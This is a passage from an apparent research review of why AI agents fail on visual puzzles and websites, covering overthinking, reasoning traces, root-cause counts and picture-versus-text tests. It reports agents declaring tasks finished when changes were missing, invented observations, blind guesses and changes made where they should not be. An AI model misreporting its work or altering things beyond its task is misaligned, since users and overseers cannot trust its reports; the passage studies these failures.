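It is less clear what the score measures. OpenAI doesn't reveal o1's reasoning, so the judge scored o1 from its actions alone, which don't show whether an agent that gave up early had thought for ten minutes or one second. Giving up early also leads to failure almost by definition, so part of the link between "overthinking" and failure comes from how the researchers defined the score. The score might be better described as a measure of how little the agent interacted with its environment.

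Later work on effort settings suggests that thinking and acting don't have to compete. *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?* (2026) sorted agents' reasoning by purpose. At higher effort, agents could spend a smaller share of their reasoning on drawing conclusions from information they already had and a larger share on retrieving information, interpreting it, checking results and recovering from errors. Raising the effort setting therefore changes how an agent interacts with its environment as well as how much it deliberates. Some of Sonnet's gain on TuringSpace may have come from looking again more often.

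Agents also make the opposite mistake of acting when they should leave things alone. *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (2026) gave GPT-5.4 mini reports of bugs that didn't exist. The model correctly left the code unchanged in 61.5% of cases at low effort and 65.8% at the highest, a difference well within the margin of error. Changing the prompt helped more. A reminder in the prompt also reduced GPT-5's needless clicks on switches. The amount of thinking doesn't seem to be the main problem in either case.

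### Too much, badly placed or too slow

Overthinking is a weak general explanation for why agents fail. The strongest evidence for it is Gemini 3.5 Flash, the only one of the ten models in *CLASHarness* that got worse at high effort. Its score fell from 13.5% at low effort to 3.0% at high. Its reasoning got stuck in loops that used up its steps, and it reached the 20-step limit in 91.9% of its failed rounds. A larger limit might have reduced the drop.

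Less thinking doesn't reliably save tokens. *ScrambleToolBench* (2026) tested tool-using agents on series of five tasks. With more reasoning effort, the average number of tasks Gemini 3.1 Pro completed per series rose from 3.4 to 5, while its cost per solved task hardly changed. An agent that thinks less at each step may search longer and fail more often, and failed attempts also use tokens.

Overthinking is better defined as badly placed reasoning. An agent overthinks when it deliberates over something it could simply look at or try, even though its total number of tokens may be ordinary. The pointing experiments support this definition directly, because the same model with the same amount of training can lose accuracy by reasoning about "Submit" and gain it by reasoning about "the button above 'Email'". The allocation ratio also supports it, though only as a correlation. The definition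 also explains why a single effort setting for a whole task is an imprecise remedy, since lowering it cuts reasoning from the plan as well as before the easy clicks.

Slowness is a separate failure, because a model can reason correctly and still answer too late. *Efficient GUI Agents* (2026), a survey, cites a pointing system in which slower thinking raised the processing time from 2.6 to 5.4 seconds. Over 20 clicks, that would add almost a minute. At an assumed speed of 100 tokens a second, Kimi K3's thinking on one TuringSpace puzzle would take four minutes and Astra's about three seconds, while people needed 33 seconds for the whole puzzle. TuringSpace has no time limit, so slowness did not hurt Kimi K3 there. On live pages, however, GPT-5's long reasoning ran into CAPTCHA timeouts, a failure that a test without a time limit would miss.

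## Labelled reasoning traces: what happens to an early mistake

To find out what models use their thinking for, Ding and colleagues studied the written reasoning of three models that had failed TuringSpace puzzles. They followed one mistake in each attempt from where it first appeared to the end.

### One wrong belief per attempt

Ding and colleagues collected all 293 failed attempts by Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and Qwen3.8-27B on one variant of each puzzle. These models are among those that produce the most reasoning, and researchers can read all of it because the models are open-weight. After reading a sample by hand, they concluded that each failure came from a single "decisive wrong belief", meaning a misreading of the screen or a wrong assumption about the task that determined the outcome.

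An AI judge, Claude Opus 5.5, then labelled every attempt. It received the model's reasoning and actions, the cause of the failure and the correct solution. The median attempt had 11,600 thinking tokens and the longest about 202,000, so the researchers split the text into numbered segments and had the judge cite the segments that supported its labels.

The judge recorded how far each model got in revising its belief, using four nested levels. A model *doubts* the belief if it writes that the belief may be wrong or mentions the right alternative in any form. It *reasons out* the right alternative if it states most or all of the correct answer as its own conclusion and supports it with an observation or calculation. It *gives up* the belief if it no longer holds the belief at the end, and *corrects* it if it ends with the right view.

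In 68% of the attempts, the wrong belief appeared within the first two steps, by which point the median attempt had used 18% of its thinking tokens. The models doubted the belief in 89.4% of the attempts, worked out the right alternative in 19.8%, gave up the belief in 7.5% and corrected it in 6.5%. The table uses these shares to show how many attempts stopped at each point.

| Furthest point reached | Attempts | Example |
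|---|---|---|
| Never doubted the belief | 31 | Counts a pumpkin as "mostly hidden" when a wall covers about a third of it |
| Only doubted it | 204 | Notices that the seams on one tile of a photo run the wrong way, but calls the tile's orientation ambiguous |
| Reasoned out the right answer and rejected it | 36 | Finds the chair and the dog that face the same way, then picks the chair and a toy car |
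| Swapped it for another wrong belief | 3 | Confuses the front and back of a stack of cubes in one drawing, then in another |
| Corrected it | 19 | Works out where a robot vacuum bounces after it has swallowed a toy |

In 36 of the 58 attempts that reached the right answer, the model went back to the wrong one. The 58 include the three swaps, although the judge's instructions didn't require the model to have found the right answer in those attempts. Nearly all of the 19 corrections came only after the screen showed that the puzzle could no longer be solved.

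### The ball on the cylinder

One puzzle shows toys on a checkerboard floor and asks the player to tap the three that stand directly behind a red cylinder. The right answer is an orange cone, a green cube and a blue cube. A purple ball rests on top of the cylinder.

Qwen3.8-Max did all the relevant reasoning before its first click. It noticed that the ball appeared to rest on the cylinder and listed the right three toys. Then it compared the scene with puzzles it claimed to have seen before, in which toys stand only on the floor, and concluded that the ball must be on the floor behind the cylinder. That put four toys behind the cylinder when the puzzle asked for three. The model recognised that treating the ball as on top of the cylinder would fix the count. But it again recalled that in such puzzles "stacking doesn't happen", and it tapped the ball, the cone and the green cube.

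Two separate clues, the ball's appearance and the number of toys, pointed to the right answer, but the model followed a remembered rule instead. That rule may well hold for other puzzles, but Ding and colleagues hadn't yet released their puzzles, so the model can't have seen this one before.

The correct reading came first here, so this isn't really a case of an early mistake that later reasoning failed to correct. The same is true of the chair and the dog, where Qwen3.8-Max found the right pair, then measured the backrests of two chairs, decided the narrower one must be turned at an angle, and changed its answer. That chair only looked narrower because it was farther away.

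Under its instructions, the judge counts a correct passage even if the model wrote it before settling on the wrong belief. The 36 rejections therefore include both cases where the model returned to an early mistake and cases where it abandoned a correct first impression, and Ding and colleagues don't report how many of each there were. This matters for overthinking because further reasoning is only wasted if it leaves an early mistake in place, but does harm if it replaces a correct reading.

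*RiskCueBench* (2026), which tests whether models can predict danger from the early part of a video, found that rethinking sometimes failed to fix a wrong perception and sometimes replaced a correct judgement with speculation. Accuracy was 15 to 26 percentage points lower when models corrected themselves, though they may have done so mainly on videos that were hard to judge.

### Three behaviours that protect a belief

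The judge also recorded whether each of three behaviours occurred at least once in an attempt.

The first is an invented observation, in which the model reports seeing something that supports its belief but isn't on the screen. In a maze puzzle, Qwen3.8-Max described a clear path from the runner to a gem where there was an unbroken wall. The second is an invented rule about how such puzzles work, like the one about stacking. The third is a blind submission, in which the model clicks Verify while unsure of its answer, hoping to see how the page responds or to get a second chance.

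| Behaviour | All attempts | Shortest quarter | Longest quarter | Never doubted the belief | Rejected the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented observation | 74% | 58% | 85% | 55% | 86% |
| Invented rule | 66% | 41% | 85% | 16% | 89% |
| Blind submission | 55% | 36% | 74% | 32% | 81% |

The quarters are defined by thinking-token count within each model. Ding and colleagues conclude that when models reason at length, they defend the wrong belief instead of checking it against the screenshot.

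The increase with length is weaker evidence than it looks. An attempt counts if a behaviour occurs even once, so a longer trace is more likely to include each behaviour even if the model reasons the same way throughout. Suppose a short trace has a 41% chance of containing an invented rule, and so a 59% chance of containing none. At the same rate, a trace 3.6 times as long has a chance of 0.59³·⁶, or about 15%, of containing none, and so an 85% chance of containing at least one, as in the table. The other two increases would need traces only 2.2 and 3 times as long. The researchers don't give the lengths of the quarters, but the longest trace was 17 times as long as the median, so ratios of this size are likely. Counting occurrences per 1,000 tokens would have avoided the problem.

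"Invented" is also too strong a word for many of the observations. The most common form was a second look that repeated the first wrong reading, as in the maze, where the model reported the same path again after a new screenshot. If a model's vision encoder represents the wall badly, the model may see a gap every time it looks, which would be a lasting perception error rather than evidence made up to defend a belief. The judge would have had trouble telling the two apart, because the inputs Ding and colleagues list for it are all text.

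Blind submissions are partly a misunderstanding of the interface. The models guessed as if they might get a second try, but the page checks only one submission. The standing instruction told them to click Verify to submit and didn't mention this limit. In a puzzle about a folded sheet of paper, Kimi K3 saw a refresh icon and reasoned that it could probably try again. Guessing is sensible if a wrong answer has no penalty, so stating the limit in the instruction might prevent some of these submissions.

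One of the researchers checked the judge's labels for 50 attempts and agreed with 92% of them. With a sample this small, the true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from 81% to 97%. The researcher also reviewed the judge's labels rather than labelling the attempts from scratch, which tends to produce more agreement.

Agreement with the labels wouldn't show that their definitions were sensible, either. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) planted errors in models' written reasoning and had an AI judge decide whether the models corrected them. The judge overcounted corrections because it included cases in which a model ignored the planted error and computed the right answer. Human annotators classed those cases differently in a study of 500 items, and the paper identifies one clause in the judge's prompt as the most likely source of the overcount. The clause in the label definitions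 that counts a repeated misreading as an invented observation could similarly inflate the 74%.

### What a sample of failures leaves out

The 293 attempts don't include cases where a model forms a wrong belief, corrects it in time and solves the puzzle, so the 6.5% is not the rate at which models correct their beliefs. The corrections also unsurprisingly came too late, since an earlier one would often have led to success.

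Correction was still uncommon for these models, whatever happened in the missing successful attempts. The three models made 375 attempts on this variant of the puzzles, so 82 succeeded. Even if every success had begun with a wrong belief that the model then corrected, there would be 101 corrections in 375 attempts, or 27%. The same argument wouldn't work for GPT-6 Astra, which solves about three quarters of the puzzles and might correct many early mistakes.

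Leaving out the successes is a more serious problem if the three behaviours are meant to explain failure. Uppaal, Htut and colleagues (2025) point out in *Journey Before Destination* that models can also reach correct answers through steps that misdescribe the image. If invented observations are as common in successful puzzle attempts as in failed ones, they don't explain the failures.

In *Reasoning Dynamics and the Limits of Monitoring Modality Reliance in Vision-Language Models*, Sánchez Villegas, Lewis-Lim and colleagues (2026) gave 18 open models multiple-choice questions with pictures, mostly from mathematics and science. After each reasoning step, they measured the probability the model assigned to each option. The models usually settled on an answer early, and later steps mostly made them more confident in it, whether it was right or wrong.

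The researchers also measured how reasoning changed the answers:

net gain = (share of initially wrong answers that reasoning corrects) − (share of initially right answers that reasoning overturns)

For example, suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right before reasoning. If reasoning fixes 20 of the 40 wrong answers (half) and makes 6 of the 60 right ones wrong (a tenth), the net gain is 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4. Models trained to reason had clearly larger gains than ordinary ones. The Qwen3-VL reasoning models gained most when the question text contained most of the information, and gained less as more of it was moved into the image. So reasoning can correct early mistakes, but it seems to do this less well when they concern an image, as mistakes in TuringSpace usually do.

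When a model corrects a visual mistake, it may be drawing on general knowledge rather than looking again. *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) started models off with misleading reasoning and found that some recovered, often in this way. One model wrote that a kite is usually high in the sky and so is unlikely to be lower than a volleyball. Qwen3.8-Max used the same kind of argument to rule out the ball on the cylinder.

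Puzzle difficulty could also explain the link between long reasoning and the three behaviours. Ding and colleagues compared short and long traces within each model but not within each puzzle, so the longest quarter of traces probably includes more of the hard puzzles. *Adaptive Look, Flexible Thought* (2026) found that wrong answers came with longer reasoning on reasoning tests, and attributes this to harder problems needing more exploration. It found no clear link between length and accuracy on perception tests.

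### Whether long reasoning drifts away from the image

Wrong beliefs might persist because the model gradually stops using the image. Researchers often study this by measuring attention, the weights that determine how strongly each new token draws on earlier parts of the input. *More Thinking, Less Seeing?* (2025) reported that attention to the image falls as reasoning gets longer. *More Thought, Less Accuracy?* (2025) called the effect "visual forgetting" and found that showing the image again at regular intervals improved results by about 1.5% over ordinary reasoning. *Look Light, Think Heavy* (2026) found the same shift in newer reasoning models, including Kimi-VL. *Correcting Visual Blur Induced by Attention Distraction to Reduce Hallucinations* (2026) reported that tokens written with the least attention to the image are the most likely to describe something that isn't there.

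That last result is only a statistical association. Falling attention to the image could be harmless if the model extracts the necessary information at the start. *Rethinking Visual Token Retention in Multimodal Reasoning* (Sammani and Deligiannis, 2026) tested this by deleting the image from the memory of eight models partway through their answers. Deleting it after 200 tokens usually reduced accuracy only slightly. Qwen3-VL-8B, for example, fell from 72.3% to 71.7% on a set of mathematics problems.

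But many answers were probably complete or nearly complete after 200 tokens, so the results from deleting the picture after 50 tokens are more informative. The same model's score stayed at about 74% on HallusionBench, which tests whether models are misled by illusions and false assumptions. On LogicVista, a set of visual logic problems, its score fell from 50.9% to 34.4%. How long a model needs the picture therefore depends on the task, and TuringSpace's puzzles are probably more like the logic problems.

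Changing the picture tests more directly whether a model rechecks it. Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?*, let models reason about one picture, then replaced it with a very similar one that had a different answer. They added a sentence such as "Wait, let me check the image again" to the model's reasoning and let it continue. The largest model, Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking, answered 88.8% of the questions correctly when given the second picture from the start, but only 34.1% after the swap. Models trained to think at length lost more accuracy. The thinking version of Qwen3-VL-32B dropped 48.3 points, compared with 17.9 for the ordinary version.

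Accuracy fell steadily as the researchers kept more of the earlier reasoning before the swap. Because the questions stayed the same, difficulty can't explain this decline, though it might in Ding and colleagues' comparison. However, the model also states its answer in the later parts of the reasoning, so accuracy may fall because the model has committed to an answer rather than because the reasoning is longer.

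In *Seeing Right, Writing Wrong*, Zhang (2026) separated the effect of reasoning length from the effect of its content, using reasoning of up to 512 tokens. The questions were about depth and position, such as which of two overlapping shapes is in front. With neutral filler of the same length as the model's reasoning, accuracy stayed within 2.3 points of answering directly. Accuracy recovered by at most 0.8 points when the image was shown again after the reasoning. Neither length nor forgetting the image caused the errors in these short answers.

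The model's written reasoning mostly determined its final answer. Zhang kept each model's own reasoning, removed the conclusion, and replaced the picture with one where the other shape was in front. On a scale where 100 means that the answer always follows the picture, direct answers scored up to 76.5, while answers after the reasoning scored at most 8.9. In three models, a simple classifier could still identify the true depth order from the model's internal activity, with 88–93% accuracy, at the point where the model wrote down the order. A model can therefore represent the correct order internally, write the wrong one, and then base its answer on what it wrote.

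Not every model does this. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon followed the new picture even when it contradicted their own text. Qwen3.8-Max and two other models followed the text, but Zhang ran those three with reasoning switched off, which may explain the difference. Ding and colleagues' results for open-weight models may not extend to the strongest proprietary ones.

Browser agents have an advantage over a model partway through a long chain of reasoning because each new screenshot arrives in a separate turn. When Shi and colleagues had the user send a new message asking for another look, Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking recovered from 34.1% to 85.4%. This supports Anthropic's advice to tell an agent to examine a new screenshot after every step. The advice may not help an agent that misreads the second screenshot in the same way as the first, as Qwen3.8-Max did in the maze.

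### What the written reasoning can reveal

Zhang found that a model's written reasoning affects its answer, at least when the reasoning is short. When he replaced the first spatial claim in a model's reasoning with the true one and let the model continue, five of six models scored 14 to 35 points higher than when they answered directly.

The reasoning text is less reliable about where a claim came from. Sánchez Villegas and colleagues gave models mathematics problems contained entirely in an image and added a misleading hint to the prompt, for example that a Stanford professor had said the answer was B. The hints made the models more likely to answer incorrectly. Another model read the reasoning and judged whether the answer had come mainly from the text of the prompt or from the image.

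The models trained to reason mentioned the hint more often than the others did. But they also included it in long, fluent explanations, which a judge unaware of the hint often mistook for a genuine reading of the picture. The shorter explanations from ordinary models were less convincing because they conflicted with the image. The long traces that researchers most want to label may therefore be the hardest to interpret.

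Qwen3.8-Max's rule about stacking could therefore be the reason it chose the ball, or a justification for a choice it was already inclined to make. Researchers can't tell which from the trace alone, but they could delete the sentences about stacking and let the model continue from there, or add a line to the puzzle saying that toys may stand on top of one another. If the model still tapped the ball, the rule probably wasn't what misled it.

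## Failure counts and picture-for-text swaps: seeing, planning or acting

Qwen3.8-Max misplaced the ball on the cylinder before it clicked anything, so better clicking wouldn't have prevented the failure. To find out how often failures start with seeing, planning or acting, researchers have sorted failed attempts by cause, given models the same puzzle as a picture and as text, and trained one ability at a time.

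### The first decisive error in 380 puzzle attempts

The three best models on TuringSpace, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, failed 385 attempts in total. Ding and colleagues excluded five because Gemini had refused to answer, and assigned each of the other 380 one root cause, defined as the earliest error that decided the outcome. Claude Opus 5.5 labelled the attempts, then one of the researchers independently labelled them all. The two agreed on 90.3%, and the table uses the researcher's labels.

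| Root cause | Example | Astra | Opus | Argon | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Perception** | | 49 | 80 | 88 | 217 |
| Misjudged depth | Thinks the nearest glass holds the most water because it looks largest | 40 | 60 | 52 | 152 |
| Missed or confused an object | Leaves two similar tiles of a picture swapped | 2 | 13 | 21 | 36 |
| Misjudged an angle or length | Straightens a photo but leaves it 3° off | 7 | 7 | 15 | 29 |
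| **Reasoning** | | 33 | 43 | 59 | 135 |
| Tested the wrong property | Picks large objects for a rabbit to hide behind without checking the space behind them | 6 | 19 | 14 | 39 |
| Mispredicted motion | Steps onto a plank that is turning away | 10 | 11 | 13 | 34 |
| Imagined a rotation or fold wrongly | Folds a letter the wrong way round on a cube | 7 | 5 | 21 | 33 |
| Confused viewpoints | Counts a person twice because two cameras show them | 4 | 4 | 9 | 17 |
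| Planned badly | Pushes one crate into the only path of another | 6 | 4 | 2 | 12 |
| **Interaction** | | 15 | 7 | 6 | 28 |
| Skipped a key frame | Steps through nine frames at once and misses the moment when two people make eye contact | 15 | 7 | 6 | 28 |

Perception errors account for 57.1% of the failures, reasoning errors for 35.5% and skipped frames for 7.4%. No attempt failed because of a misplaced click.

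New screenshots didn't prevent the misreadings. In closed-loop manipulation and multi-step planning, where every action brings a new screenshot, perception errors were the deciding error in 85 of 129 failures. The model that left the photo tilted by 3° had looked at the result and judged it level. Among these three models, the better ones failed less often mainly because they misread less. Gemini has 56 more labelled failures than Astra, and perception errors account for 39 of the 56.

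Astra failed least often overall but skipped more key frames than the other two models combined. This may be partly because of its prompt. Ding and colleagues ran each model with its developer's own setup, and OpenAI's prompt includes advice to combine several actions into one turn when possible. The Claude and Gemini models received no such advice.

The 57.1% also depends on the order in which the labeller considers the causes. The labeller first checks for a perception error, meaning that the model misread a screenshot it had already received. A failure can be labelled as reasoning only if the model read the scene correctly, and interaction is considered last. If a model misjudges the position of a crate and would have pushed it into a dead end anyway, the failure counts only as perception. The definition assumes that the attempt would probably have succeeded without the first error, but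 the researchers didn't test this by rerunning puzzles with the missing fact supplied. The rules also treat accepting a visible mismatch as misreading the screen, though a model could see a 3° tilt and consider it good enough.

The finding about clicks needs a similar qualification. A missed click rarely decides the outcome when the next screenshot shows the result and the model has up to 50 steps. The AI judge could also read a model's reasoning only when the developer's interface returned it. Without a stated target, the judge cannot tell whether a model that clicked the wrong object misread the scene or aimed badly.

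Misjudged depth accounts for 152 of the failures, but ordinary web pages are flat. Without those 152, perception would account for 29% of the remaining 228 failures and reasoning for 59%. The overall split is therefore a poor guide to how the same models fail when filling in a form.

### How agents fail on altered websites

BreakingWeb, the benchmark from *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions*, is closer to ordinary browser work. It has 519 tasks on seven imitation websites, including a mail service, a shop and a patient portal. An agent attempts each task once on the normal site and once after the researchers alter the site, for example by slowing its responses, adding decoy records or displaying a "Saved" message when nothing was saved. The instruction stays the same, and a competent user can still complete the task. A program scores each attempt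 by checking the data on the server, so a "Saved" message alone earns no credit.

The alterations lowered pass rates by an average of 22.9 percentage points for six agents that read the page as text. People's first-attempt pass rate fell by 10.0 points on a subset of 140 tasks. Three of the six models also worked from screenshots alone, so the table compares each one's failures in both formats. The last three columns give shares of each model's classified failures on the altered sites.

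| Model and format | Pass rate on normal sites | Declared the task finished with a change missing | Got stuck | Changed something it shouldn't have |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, text | 72.1% | 70.8% | 3.1% | 26.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, screenshots | 28.1% | 28.0% | 71.8% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.4, text | 61.3% | 76.9% | 1.8% | 21.4% |
| GPT-5.4, screenshots | 10.2% | 66.2% | 33.2% | 0.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, text | 54.5% | 61.6% | 24.5% | 13.9% |
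| Claude Opus 4.7, screenshots | 33.7% | 36.6% | 62.6% | 0.8% |

The researchers call the failures in the third column "belief failures", and these make up 75% of the six text-based agents' classified failures. With screenshots, Gemini and Claude mostly got stuck instead, nearly always by repeating the same action at least five times in a row. But two thirds of GPT-5.4's failures with screenshots were still belief failures.

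The researchers conclude that agents using screenshots often can't operate the interface. But at every step, the text-based agents also received their last action and any error message it had produced, while the screenshot agents received neither. Without that feedback, an agent has less reason to try something else after a failed click.

A program assigned the labels, mainly from how each run ended. An agent that clicks the same unresponsive spot ten times and then declares itself finished is labeled a belief failure, but if it keeps clicking until it runs out of steps, it is labeled stuck. Both runs could have the same cause. The rules also don't distinguish repetition caused by poor aim from repetition caused by a false belief about what the button does.

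The 3,037 classified failures exclude another 432 that fit none of the study's types. Most of these were runs that ended without a declaration. The pass rates imply that 250 of the 432 came from text-based agents, which all ran on Claude models, and 129 from GPT-5.4 with screenshots. Including them would lower the share of belief failures from 75% to 66% for the text-based agents and from 66% to 49% for GPT-5.4 with screenshots.

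The researchers also planted some of the false beliefs. In 504 of the text-based agents' 3,114 runs on altered sites, the site returned a forged report of success, and about 350 of these runs failed. In one of them, Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted a return to the shop, read the forged confirmation correctly and stopped without checking the order. Forged reports can explain at most about a quarter of the text-based agents' belief failures. The study doesn't classify failures on the normal sites, so it is unknown whether false beliefs are as dominant there.

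### Operations that aren't on the screen

*Naive Visual Memory is Not Enough* describes a failure that doesn't fit neatly under seeing, planning or acting. In "hidden operation blindness", an agent doesn't find an operation that it can reach only through another step, such as opening a menu, right-clicking or using a keyboard shortcut. In one trace, the agent has to create a bookmark folder but presses Ctrl+Shift+B, which only shows or hides the bookmarks bar. In another, it looks for a slide transition in the Slide menu, although the settings are behind an icon in the sidebar. Both are cases of interface misunderstanding, because the agent understands the goal and has nothing on the screen to misread, but doesn't know how the program works.

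The study's other three categories are misreading the state of the screen, grounding errors, and "cognitive failures" such as pursuing the wrong goal or stopping too early. An AI judge looked for all four in runs by GPT-5.4 mini. It found hidden operation blindness in 67.1% of 316 desktop tasks from OSWorld but only 8.0% of 50 web tasks from a benchmark called WebForge. Grounding errors were more common on the web (70.0%) than on the desktop (27.5%). The researchers attribute these differences to interface design, since desktop programs keep many commands in menus, while web pages show most of their controls but pack small ones closely together.

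The 70.0% figure doesn't necessarily contradict the absence of decisive misclicks in TuringSpace. GPT-5.4 mini is a smaller, older model, and the judge could label a task with every type of error it found in the run. Long tasks also give a model many chances to misclick. A model that misses only 3% of its clicks would miss at least once in 70% of 40-click tasks.

These labels are also little help in identifying which error decided the outcome. GPT-5.4 mini solved 18.3% of the desktop tasks, and the judge found a cognitive failure in 82.6% of all desktop tasks, which is practically every task the model failed. Because the label applies to nearly every failure, it can't distinguish one cause from another.

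An experiment with memory has the same problem. The researchers gave the agent screenshots from similar past tasks, which reduced misreadings slightly but raised hidden operation blindness from 67.1% to 78.8% of tasks and grounding errors from 27.5% to 36.1%. The success rate still rose to 20.4%, a gain of about seven tasks that could be luck. Cropping the stored screenshots to the area each action changed raised it to 25.8%. The full system also selected memories more carefully and added examples of how to recover from mistakes. It cut the share of tasks with a misreading from 68.3% to 32.3%, but success rose only to 27.2%. If misreadings had caused those failures, removing half of them should have raised success far more. Most of the tasks probably contained other errors that were enough to cause failure.

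### The same board as a picture and as text

Giving a model the same puzzle in two forms tests a cause directly. Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Grid*, did this with Sokoban, a game in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. The player can't pull a box back, so one bad push can make a level unsolvable. Models received each of 225 levels both as a picture and as a grid of text symbols, with otherwise identical instructions. The difference measures how much accuracy a model loses by having to read the picture:

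visual cost = accuracy with text − accuracy with the picture

The researchers also asked simpler questions about the boards, such as the row and column of a marked square or what happens after one move. The table gives accuracy when the boards are shown as pictures and as text. In the last pair of columns, the model makes at most three moves at a time and then sees the updated board.

| Model | Find a square: picture | Text | Predict one move: picture | Text | Solve the level: picture | Text |
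|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 | 89.7% | 99.2% | 99.4% | 98.2% | 81.3% | 85.3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 97.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 87.1% | 84.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 23.3% | 83.3% | 50.0% | 81.0% | 5.8% | 32.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct | 29.6% | 81.2% | 28.7% | 28.7% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | 11.2% | 24.6% | 20.7% | 22.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 5.8% | 24.6% | 23.7% | 30.0% | 0.4% | 5.3% |
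| MiniCPM-V 4.6 | 0.8% | 4.2% | 19.7% | 20.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Switching between pictures and text changed the success rates of GPT-6.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash by less than 5 points, both with an updated board and when they had to give the whole solution at once. Reading the board therefore isn't what limits them. Zhang and colleagues attribute the models' failures to planning, partly because both models pass the checks on reading and rules. More direct evidence is that 131 of their 140 failed attempts with an updated board ended in a position from which the level could not be solved. When GPT-6.1 had to give the whole solution at once, its success rate with pictures fell from 78.7% for one box to 45.3% for three, and its success rate with text also fell.

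The five open models solved almost nothing from pictures, but only Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking failed mainly because it couldn't read the board. Printing row and column numbers along the edge of the picture raised its accuracy at finding squares from 23.3% to 75.4%, and its success at solving levels from 5.8% to 18.7%, so much of its trouble was with counting rows and columns. Many tables on web pages lack the row and column labels that spreadsheets have.

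The other four models couldn't reliably predict the result of a single move even from text. Three of them were right 89–98% of the time when given the contents of the two squares ahead of the player, so they could apply the rules to those squares but not to a whole board. The fourth, MiniCPM-V 4.6, failed even with this help, so it probably couldn't apply the rules at all.

Zhang and colleagues check whether a model can apply the rules before checking whether it can read the picture, whereas Ding and colleagues consider perception first. The order matters for Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct, which is much worse at finding squares in pictures than in text. A labeller who started with perception would probably attribute its failures to misreading the picture, but Zhang and colleagues attribute them to its use of the rules, because it would fail even if it read every board perfectly.

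A model that reads pictures badly can still have a small visual cost if it solves few of the boards it reads correctly. Suppose a model reads 55% of boards correctly. If it can solve 84% of the boards it has read correctly, its visual cost is 38 points. If it can solve only 9% of them, the cost is 4 points. Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking shows the same effect. Its visual cost was 7.6 points when it had to solve a Sokoban level in one answer and 37.7 points in step-by-step mazes, where it could undo a bad move. GPT-6.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash solved at least 66% of the Sokoban levels from text in every setting, so a serious reading problem would have been visible in their scores.

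How accurately GPT-6.1 reads the board depends on how the board looks. On mazes in flat colours without grid lines, it located only 43.3% of the squares. Adding numbers along the edge raised this to 88.8%.

### When text is no easier

Earlier models had more trouble with flat boards. *VisGym* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 17 interactive tasks, such as mazes, jigsaws and rotating objects. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro, averaged 46.6% on the easy settings and 26.0% on the hard ones. The models act mostly through short commands such as "move" or "swap", so imprecise clicking can't explain most of the failures.

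For four of the tasks, the researchers also drew the puzzle in text characters. GPT-5 improved on most of them, often solving three to four times as many puzzles, so its main difficulty was probably reading the pictures. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved on one task, got worse on another and hardly changed on the other two. The open-weight models did badly in both formats. GPT-5 gained much more from the text versions than GPT-6.1 did, most likely because OpenAI's newer models read such boards much better, although the two models were also given different puzzles and text versions.

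Every model did much better with the picture than with text on one task, in which the player corrects an equation by moving a matchstick. Digits drawn with text characters come out distorted. Replacing the picture with text therefore compares two particular ways of presenting a puzzle, and the text version can be harder to read.

Another experiment shows how a perception error can look like a decision to stop too early. Wang and colleagues gave models a picture of the solved puzzle at the start, which usually helped. But on the matchstick equation and a puzzle with zoomed-in views, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro got worse and often stopped while the puzzle still visibly differed from the solved picture. They then gave Gemini pairs of pictures, one unsolved and one solved, and asked whether the two looked exactly the same. Gemini wrongly answered yes for 57% of the matchstick pairs and 80% of the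 zoomed-in pairs, compared with at most 18% on the other three tasks.

The failures in ordinary *VisGym* runs are just as hard to sort. An AI annotator, GPT-4.1, found four recurring patterns across tasks: repeating one action, losing track of the state, stopping early and ignoring visual information. In the published example of stopping early, Gemma 3 27B tries one illegal matchstick move after another, then gives up on the puzzle as possibly broken. But the run had already gone wrong in the first response, which described the equation as "0 1 + 2 3 = 4 5 6 7", apparently because the model mistook the numbers that label each position for the equation itself.

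Wang and colleagues also removed messages such as "Cannot move into a wall", so the models had to judge from the next picture whether a move had worked. Every model's average success fell. The missing error messages could plausibly explain some of the repetition by BreakingWeb's screenshot agents.

Models also did worse when they kept the whole history of a run. Average success on four tasks was highest with about four turns, perhaps because older pictures show a state that no longer exists. The best length depended on the task. GPT-5 did better with a longer history when it had to learn how far each command moves a matchstick, while Gemini 2.5 Pro did steadily worse with more history on sliding-block puzzles.

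### Training one ability at a time

If a model fails because one of its abilities is weak, training that ability should help more than training another. Zhang and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, the model that had trouble reading the board. They trained only its vision part, using 20,000 questions about what is on a board and where.

After training, the model's accuracy at finding squares in pictures rose from 23.3% to 90.8%. It also improved on tasks it hadn't practised. Its accuracy at predicting single moves from pictures rose from 50.0% to 89.3%, and the share of Sokoban levels it solved rose from 5.8% to 20.4%. In mazes, which weren't in the training data, its success at giving the whole route at once rose from 13.8% to 67.1%. The part that plans hadn't changed, so misreading the pictures must have caused many of the earlier failures. But the model still failed about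 four fifths of the Sokoban levels, mostly by getting into unsolvable positions, as it had before.

The same questions didn't help Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, which has the same architecture but couldn't apply the rules. It learned to find every square, but its accuracy at predicting single moves stayed at 20.7%. Training it on the rules as well raised this to 84.3%, but it still solved no levels, now failing to keep track of several moves in a row.

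Ding and colleagues instead trained only the language part of Qwen3.5-9B, keeping the vision encoder and the layer that connects the two fixed. This training, which used no written reasoning, raised the model's TuringSpace score from 1.6% to 33.1% on puzzles with new layouts and images.

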